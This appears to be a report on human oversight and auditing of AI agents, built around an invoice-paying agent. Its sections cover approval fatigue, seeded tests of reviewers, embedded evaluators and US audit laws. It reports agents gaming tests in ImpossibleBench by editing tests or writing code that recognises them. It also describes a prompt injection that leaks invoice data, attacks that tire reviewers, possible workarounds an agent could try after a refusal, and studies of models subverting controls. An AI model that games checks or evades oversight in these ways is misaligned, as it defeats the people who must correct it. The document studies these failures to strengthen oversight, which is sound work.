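*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that approval can miss. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the file. When the agent asks to send the file, the tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

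Some systems instead ask users to approve a whole plan, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may more often contain something they want to change. Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent keeps to it.

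As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving individual actions towards supervising the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, found that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. However, users can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and agents make some important choices without telling them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) deals with such choices, including assumptions an agent makes when its instructions are incomplete. If the invoice agent assumes that an invoice with no stated currency is in euros, nobody is asked to approve that assumption.

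A later review can find the mistake by comparing payments with contracts or by investigating a supplier's complaint. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the party that delegates authority, the person who operates the controls, and the people affected by a decision, who need their own way to contest it. If the invoice agent makes a wrong payment, suppliers should therefore be able to report it to someone other than the agent.

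The company therefore needs all three kinds of oversight. Approval matters most for irreversible actions. Requiring it for a 300-euro payment to a supplier the company has used for ten years would be wasteful.

### Whether overseers correct errors

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the larger experiments on this question. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

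One group of professionals decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They often disagreed with both, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. But their disagreements with the generic AI did not cancel out its bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

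The pay scheme may explain part of this, because most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. In interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests they lacked standing and competence as well as attention. The Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which participants chose three of five candidates with and without biased advice.

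Both experiments concerned advice, whereas an agent asks permission to act. Hossain and colleagues tested approval requests by giving each of 80 volunteers six proper and six unsafe ones through one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
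| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to explain the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who saw more facts made better decisions, although they also refused slightly more proper requests. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain. After adjustment, linking them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were linked. Reviewers using the best interface still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, and an employee who sees one unsafe request a month may be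 less alert.

Reviewers may also believe they have checked more than they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

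*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research in this field for relying mostly on artificial tasks. The invoice company therefore can't use the results to estimate how many wrong payments its employees would catch. The results are still a good reason for an auditor not to accept an approval step as proof that people catch errors.

### Criteria for the invoice agent

A criterion for human authority over the invoice agent might read:

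> Only employees may change a supplier's bank details. The agent needs an employee's approval for any payment that brings the total paid on an invoice above 5,000 euros, and for the first payment to any new account. It may make other payments alone. No reviewer may decide more than 12 requests an hour or 50 a day. Each request must show the supplier, the amount, the account number and when it last changed, the order and delivery record, earlier payments on the invoice, and any earlier refusal. The software must take these facts from the company's records, not from the agent's summary. A reviewer may refuse a request without anyone else's consent, and an unanswered request counts as refused. After a refusal, the agent may not pay any part of the invoice by any route unless an employee approves a new request. From January to June, reviewers must refuse at least 55 of 60 wrong payments that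 the auditor plants, and no more than 10 per cent of proper ones.

The first paragraph sorts decisions into the three classes that China's Implementation Opinions call for. The rule on unanswered requests follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which agents resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

No study establishes the right number of approvals per hour. A limit of twelve an hour leaves five minutes for each, enough to open the invoice and compare it with the order. An employee who approved 300 invoices in an eight-hour day would have had 96 seconds for each, and the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took less than that. The daily limit is based on Anthropic's finding that paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The company should treat both limits as starting points and lower them if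 reviewers do badly in the planted tests.

A limit also helps against deliberate overload. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests. With a limit, a flood of requests would delay payments instead of rushing the reviewers.

The limit is practical only if the company reserves few decisions for human approval. If about 100 of the agent's 800 monthly payments need approval, reviewers spend a little over eight hours a month on them. At the same pace, the 22,000 approvals a month implied by Waghmare and Sufi's figures would take more than 1,800 hours.

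The auditor can check that refusals take effect by looking for each refused invoice in the bank's records, including under other amounts and accounts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) argues that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent executes. The auditor should also include employees' refusals when testing what the agent tries after a block, since the agent might split the payment or ask a different employee.

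### Why few refusals prove little

Companies can easily count how often reviewers approve or override an agent, but these rates are weak evidence of effective authority. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts; its earlier article on auto mode put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

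The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Let w be the share of the agent's requests that are wrong, r the share of wrong requests that reviewers refuse, and f the share of proper requests that they refuse. The override rate is then

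o = wr + (1 − w)f.

The company observes o but not the three quantities that produce it. Suppose reviewers refuse 3 of the invoice agent's 300 requests in a quarter, an override rate of 1 per cent. Very different situations could lie behind this figure:

| Wrong requests from the agent | Wrong requests refused | Proper requests refused | Wrong payments approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
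| 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be making many mistakes or reviewers may be rejecting good proposals. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals sometimes overrode the fair AI in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences.

Records of reviewers' activity can help disprove a claim that someone checked a decision, but they can't confirm it. An approval two seconds after the request appeared shows that nobody compared the invoice with the order. But a reviewer who took five minutes to approve it may have checked carefully or been on the phone about something else.

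### A seeded test of the reviewers

The auditor can measure r directly by planting wrong payments among the ordinary requests. Suppose the auditor plants 60 over six months, 12 of each of five kinds: duplicate invoices, inflated amounts, goods that never arrived, invented suppliers and forged letters about a new account. The software blocks each planted payment after the reviewer's decision, so no money leaves the company. Reviewers know tests take place but not which requests are tests.

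The reviewers refuse 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. Because 60 tests are only a sample, the auditor also calculates a range for the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard method for proportions. With p as the observed share, n as the number of tests and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.75 and n = 60, this gives 0.735 ± 0.107, or about 63 to 84 per cent. The auditor can say that the reviewers probably catch more than half of such payments, but not that they catch 80 per cent. The reviewers therefore fail the criterion, which requires 55 refusals because that is the smallest number out of 60 for which the whole interval lies above 80 per cent.

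The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful if only a few people review the payments. Suppose three reviewers each received 20 planted payments and refused 19, 17 and 9 of them. The total refused is still 45, but one reviewer approved 11 of their 20, so the company's protection depends on who is on duty. The auditor should report results for each reviewer and each kind of payment, even though these results are less certain because each is based on fewer tests.

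As with a monitor, the auditor also has to measure errors on proper requests. The planted payments should remain a small part of the work, here 60 of about 660 requests. If half the requests were wrong, reviewers would probably become more careful than usual and the result would be too favourable.

### When the agent refers a problem to a person

Human authority also depends on whether an agent brings problems to someone who can decide what to do about them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines this using coding tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. Agents are told to follow the instructions, so they can pass the tests only by disobeying, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. The paper counts every such pass as cheating.

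They then also let the agents flag a task for human intervention by submitting a phrase. On the set of realistic software tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 54 to 9 per cent and that of its o3 model from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only a little.

The agents' instructions also affected how often they cheated. On a set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the least effective instructions, but only 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain if it found flawed tests.

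The experiment doesn't show how people would have handled the flagged tasks, because flagging ended the run immediately, without a person answering or the agent waiting for an answer. Bouke also points out that the benchmark did not record flagging as a separate outcome. The lower cheating rate therefore doesn't show how often agents flagged a task and how often they failed it. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

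Still, the option is easy to provide, and an auditor can test it with the company's own model and instructions. The earlier test used one unpayable invoice. The auditor could expand it to 30 unpayable invoices and 30 ordinary ones, then count the necessary and unnecessary referrals. Unnecessary referrals use up the reviewers' limited hours. For each necessary referral, the auditor should check that an employee received the question and that the agent made no payment before the employee answered.

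### Whether the overseer only absorbs the blame

Critics object that human oversight can make matters worse by giving a company someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues describe the danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences. If an employee approves a well-forged invoice after the agent has checked it and every record on her screen matches, the company can say that she made the final decision, and a signed approval log would make this easier to prove.

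One possible response is to let software decide. In Anthropic's test, its automatic check caught far more planted commands than people did. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that users may have little or no control over such a reviewer, so they would lose authority over the agent's decisions as well as blame for them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

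*Better together*, a paper on human oversight under the EU AI Act, defends human involvement as a normative and political choice that societies may make even if machines could do the oversight. This is a reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't make it fair to blame an employee for an error she could not have detected.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more practical approach by dividing oversight among people with explicitly assigned tasks. One person reviews individual outputs, another looks for patterns and can have the system redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, one participant argues that accountability starts with those who defined the agent's permissions. Under that view, the manager who let the invoice agent pay new accounts would have to justify that decision, no matter who approved the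 individual payment.

The objection seems right about oversight that is only formal, and dividing the work helps only if each person has effective authority over their part. A seeded test can help distinguish an employee's mistake from a failure that the company built in. Suppose the reviewers refused none of the 12 planted payments that relied on forged letters about a new account, but refused 45 of the 48 planted payments of the other four kinds. Blaming an employee who approves a real payment because of a similar forged letter would then be unreasonable. The company would need to change what reviewers see, or have someone telephone the supplier before any account number changes.

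## The access, independence and conclusions of external auditors

An auditor can plant wrong payments among an employee's approval requests only if the company gives it access to the payment software. Most of the other tests also need the company's help, such as credentials for the blocking tests or an isolated copy of the systems for a recovery drill. An auditor's conclusions therefore depend partly on how much access it has, which the company usually decides.

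### What each level of access supports

The table applies five levels of access to the company with the invoice agent. Each level includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Design effectiveness | Operating effectiveness | Strongest likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Read the payment policy | Find obvious gaps in the policy | Nothing | No assurance |
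| Internal documents and interviews | Read the gate's settings and ask staff how they use it | Judge whether the gate would catch a split payment | Very little | Limited assurance on design |
| Sampled logs | Compare payments with approvals and the bank statement | Notice cases the design didn't foresee | Check whether approval came before each sampled payment | Limited assurance on operation, or reasonable if the auditor chooses the sample and the records are complete |
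| Live testing | Attempt forbidden changes, plant wrong payments, order a stop | Confirm that the design works in practice | Check whether the control works on the day | Reasonable assurance for the date of the test, or for a longer period if the logs support it |
| A permanent place in the company | Repeat the tests and follow changes as they happen | Review each new design | Check the control throughout the period | Reasonable assurance for the whole period |

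Auditing standards don't tie assurance to access in this way, so the last column is a judgement based on their rules about evidence. Access sets only the maximum assurance an auditor can give. An auditor who works on site but has no time to run tests couldn't give even limited assurance that the bank-details block works. But little access can be enough for a negative conclusion. If the published payment policy lets the agent change account numbers, the auditor can report a design flaw from the policy alone.

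METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has worked with Anthropic at two of these levels. When METR reviewed a pilot report on the risks of Anthropic's models, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An outsider can judge from such evidence whether the company's reasoning is coherent, but most of the facts come from the company. In a later review, METR noted that the report it was assessing relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

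In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. METR reports that the attacks revealed several new weaknesses. Interviews could not have revealed weaknesses that Anthropic's staff didn't know about.

Live testing can also miss a lot if the auditor receives only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs. For example, testing the invoice agent's model would not reveal an unmonitored second login to the bank.

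### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These "embedded" evaluators were to have access similar to an employee's. By early December, both companies had announced arrangements, but on very different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Limits on access |
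|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff assess risks, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with less access than METR |
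| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models subvert controls | OpenAI approves staff contacts and may withhold some information |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, on agreed terms |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a research lab | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
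| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitors training and helps to correct faults | "Deep access", with no definition |

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge, at least with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The other two evaluators have less access, so even Anthropic is far from fully meeting the pledge.

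OpenAI's programme is more limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

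Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right, since an employee can normally speak to colleagues without the company first approving each one. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a weaker promise, the White House accord of 29 September, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

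Restrictions on interviews matter because employees often know which controls people work around. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make interviews with them weaker evidence whatever the reason for the dismissals.

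Some of the planned work bears directly on controls over agents. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim concerns past events, so Apollo needs complete records to confirm it. To test the fourth, it can plant examples of such reasoning and count how many the monitors detect. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's work is much less like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

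### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company.

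Being paid by the company doesn't necessarily compromise an auditor's independence. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, and refusing all payment would leave the work to organisations funded by donors. The larger concern is a fee that depends on the result, or a consulting contract that the auditor would lose after an unfavourable report. The invoice company could reduce this pressure by having its board, rather than the manager responsible for the agent, appoint the auditor for several years at a fixed fee.

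Management chooses the evaluators at both AI companies, so it can avoid those known for harsh reports. X was similarly able to replace its auditor after the first audits under the Digital Services Act. A regulator could instead appoint auditors or approve a list of them, but no current US arrangement for frontier developers gives a regulator that role.

Control over publication has been the most contested issue. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic has since adopted three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier need its approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and may publish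 without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI fall between these. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

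That right lets an auditor give a narrower conclusion without misleading anyone. Suppose the invoice company won't let its auditor see the log of refused payments. The auditor could still report that 800 payments had the required approval, while stating that nobody outside the company had checked how often the gate refused a request. Without that second statement, a reader might assume that the auditor had tested the gate.

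### Whether enough auditors exist

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Krell is commenting from outside, but the external investigators of OpenAI's July incident had the same difficulty. They spent six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

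The shortage also weakens independence. METR works with both companies, so if it lost access to either, few organisations could replace it. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but reduce the number of people available for each audit.

The large accounting firms have far more staff and long experience of testing controls, but in the Digital Services Act audits several of them said they gave no assurance on algorithmic systems. A joint team of accountants and AI specialists seems most practical. For the invoice agent, the accountants could test the approvals and payments while the specialists tested the monitor. This would need fewer specialists than auditing a developer, because the agent has a narrow job and the bank keeps its own records.

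### What US rules require

California has begun to regulate who may audit AI, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), will prohibit anyone from offering or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. It defines such an audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. An auditor who checked the invoice agent only against the company's own payment policy might therefore not need to register.

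The law's independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It may not assess a control that it designed or operated. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit, but they may take one afterwards. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

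The auditor's report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results and the evidence for them
- suitable remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards, where these fall within the scope
- the limits of the audit, including matters the auditor didn't assess and gaps in access
- a signed statement that the audit followed the law

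The fifth item would make it hard to hide a refusal of access from a reader of the report. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law also sets no minimum level of access or assurance. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

The second law creates a voluntary, more demanding status for auditors, called an independent verification organisation. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The law states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California.

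Companies may still want an audit, because one that follows the standards identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The first version of the scheme would have given developers of certified systems a complete defence against certain claims, and a later version would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The final wording seems better because a court can ask what the auditor tested. For example, an audit of the approval gate should not help a company much if the harm came from an email.

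Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, speeds up this work. According to Mondaq, the state must publish criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the register; either would be more than a year earlier than AB 1405 requires. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and on a government-verified "kill switch" for the developers' models. A kill-switch requirement would need to specify whether the switch blocks actions, halts runs or revokes access.

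Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. A developer under such a requirement can't simply avoid an audit it expects to fail, as it can in California. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), sees California's laws as a first step towards audit requirements there too.

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which has no legal force. National Law Review describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The external auditor is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, which an auditor can't determine from documents and interviews alone. But the accord sets no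 test methods, auditor qualifications or independence standards, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results.

### New York City's mandatory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias at least once a year, and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. This criterion is much more definite than "block non-compliant behaviour", although the law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach.

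For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

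Enforcement did little to resolve this uncertainty. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The city's complaint line had also misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

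A similar law for agents could fail in the same way if it covered only agents that "replace" human decisions. The invoice company might argue that its employees make the important decisions, even though the agent pays most invoices alone. A rule covering any agent able to send payments would be easier to check, because the bank knows which logins have that permission. The regulator could then compare a list of companies with such agents against the audits it had received, without waiting for complaints.

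### Graded assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the four AI Assurance Levels and calls for audits to cover the whole organisation, including internal use of models, information security and how the company makes decisions about safety. It also argues that even the best current outside assessments rely too little on non-public information. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, heads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier developers.

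A published level would help a reader distinguish a three-week review of documents from a year of testing. But it would measure how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach the highest level and still conclude that the controls don't work. A single level for a whole company could also hide differences between controls, since an auditor might have tested the invoice agent's bank-details block thoroughly but only reviewed its recovery plan on paper.

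Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead starts from individual safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. This is closer to an ordinary audit, but the developer chooses the claims and could make easy ones while leaving out a known weakness. The two approaches would work well together if the auditor gave each claim its own level of assurance and listed important claims that the developer declined to make.

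### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A January audit of the invoice agent may no longer describe the system in use by June, even if the model is the same. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance also depends on its environment and on the software around the model.

Suppose the company changes something every week, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of disabling the bank-details block without anyone noticing. If the changes are independent and nobody repairs the block, the chance that it still works after n weeks is 0.99ⁿ, or about 59 per cent after a year. If the auditor retests the block every 13 weeks, the chance never falls below about 88 per cent before the next test. With a 2 per cent risk from each change, the figures would be 35 and 77 per cent. These risks are invented to illustrate how even small risks add up over a year.

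Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) suggests that companies review their agents periodically and whenever material changes occur. "Material" is too vague for an auditor to test, so the company and the auditor should list the changes that trigger a new test. For the invoice agent, the list might be:

| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model or the monitor | Planted improper actions for the monitor |
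| New tool, login or sub-agent | Forbidden requests through the new route, and a stop order |
| New payment limit or approval rule | Payments just above and below the limit, and split payments |
| New backup system | Restoration of sample backups, and a recovery drill |
| New approval screen or new reviewers | Planted wrong payments for the reviewers |

The auditor also needs a way to learn about these changes. The company could send the auditor a hash of the agent's settings and permissions every day. The hash wouldn't reveal changes a supplier makes to the model on its own servers, so the company's contract should require the supplier to announce them. A serious incident should also trigger a new test, even if nothing on the list has changed.

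Continuous testing doesn't depend on anyone announcing a change. Software could attempt one forbidden change to bank details through each route every day, which would reveal a complete failure of the block within about a day. The attempts should vary, because a filter could learn to refuse one test request and let others through. Daily testing suits blocks and monitors better than controls that rely on people. Sixty planted payments over six months already take up some of the reviewers' time, and no company could run a full recovery drill every day.

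Frequent testing can also compromise the auditor's independence. If the auditor's software checks the block every day and the company relies on it to find failures, the auditor is operating one of the company's controls. Under AB 1405, the auditor could not audit that control. The company should run the daily tests itself. The auditor should check that they took place, examine the failures and add unannounced tests.

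## Incident reports as evidence

An incident report is an account of a harmful or unauthorised event that a company publishes or gives to an authority. An auditor can learn from a single incident that a control failed, but can't conclude from a year without incidents that it works. Reports usually describe attempts that succeeded, and seldom give the number of attempts or the number that the controls blocked.

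A company with a poor control can still go a year without an incident report, so a clean record can be weak evidence that the control works. Let n be the number of forbidden attempts in a year, b the chance that an attempt gets past the control, and q the chance that someone notices and reports a successful one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year without a report is (1 − bq)ⁿ. With 50 attempts, a control that fails one time in ten, and one success in five reported, this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent.

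### Who must report, and how quickly

The main AI laws require reports only from certain developers and providers, and only about severe events.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
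| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, when the high-risk rules apply: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
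| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Both articles of the AI Act concern "serious incidents", which are events that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable models replaces "undue delay" with reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

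California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is a death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the second is a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as mass casualties or damage above $1 billion. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended act largely follows California's definitions.

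Most of the agent failures described so far would fall below these thresholds. The invoice company would not have to report a duplicate or diverted payment under any of the four rules, because it is neither a frontier developer nor the provider of a high-risk system. The deletion of a software company's database would probably not count either. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report of a minor case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse this. An auditor could learn something about recovery from that case, but no AI law would have required anyone to report it.

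All the deadlines also depend on what the company knows. A company that takes two months to discover an incident can still report it on time, so a record of punctual reports is not evidence that the company detects incidents well.

### A review of 22 incidents

Bouke also reviewed 22 agent incidents made public between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent had an effect outside its authorised scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test environment.

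Those 20 cases don't give a failure rate for controls. People rarely publish a report when a gate blocks a request and the agent stops, so the sample leaves out most cases in which a control worked. It also contains very few ordinary failures. Only one of the 22 incidents occurred in deployment, and the rest occurred in evaluations, internal tests or training. This is probably because a developer may write up a failed test at length, whereas a company whose agent pays an invoice twice is more likely to correct its ledger without reporting the error.

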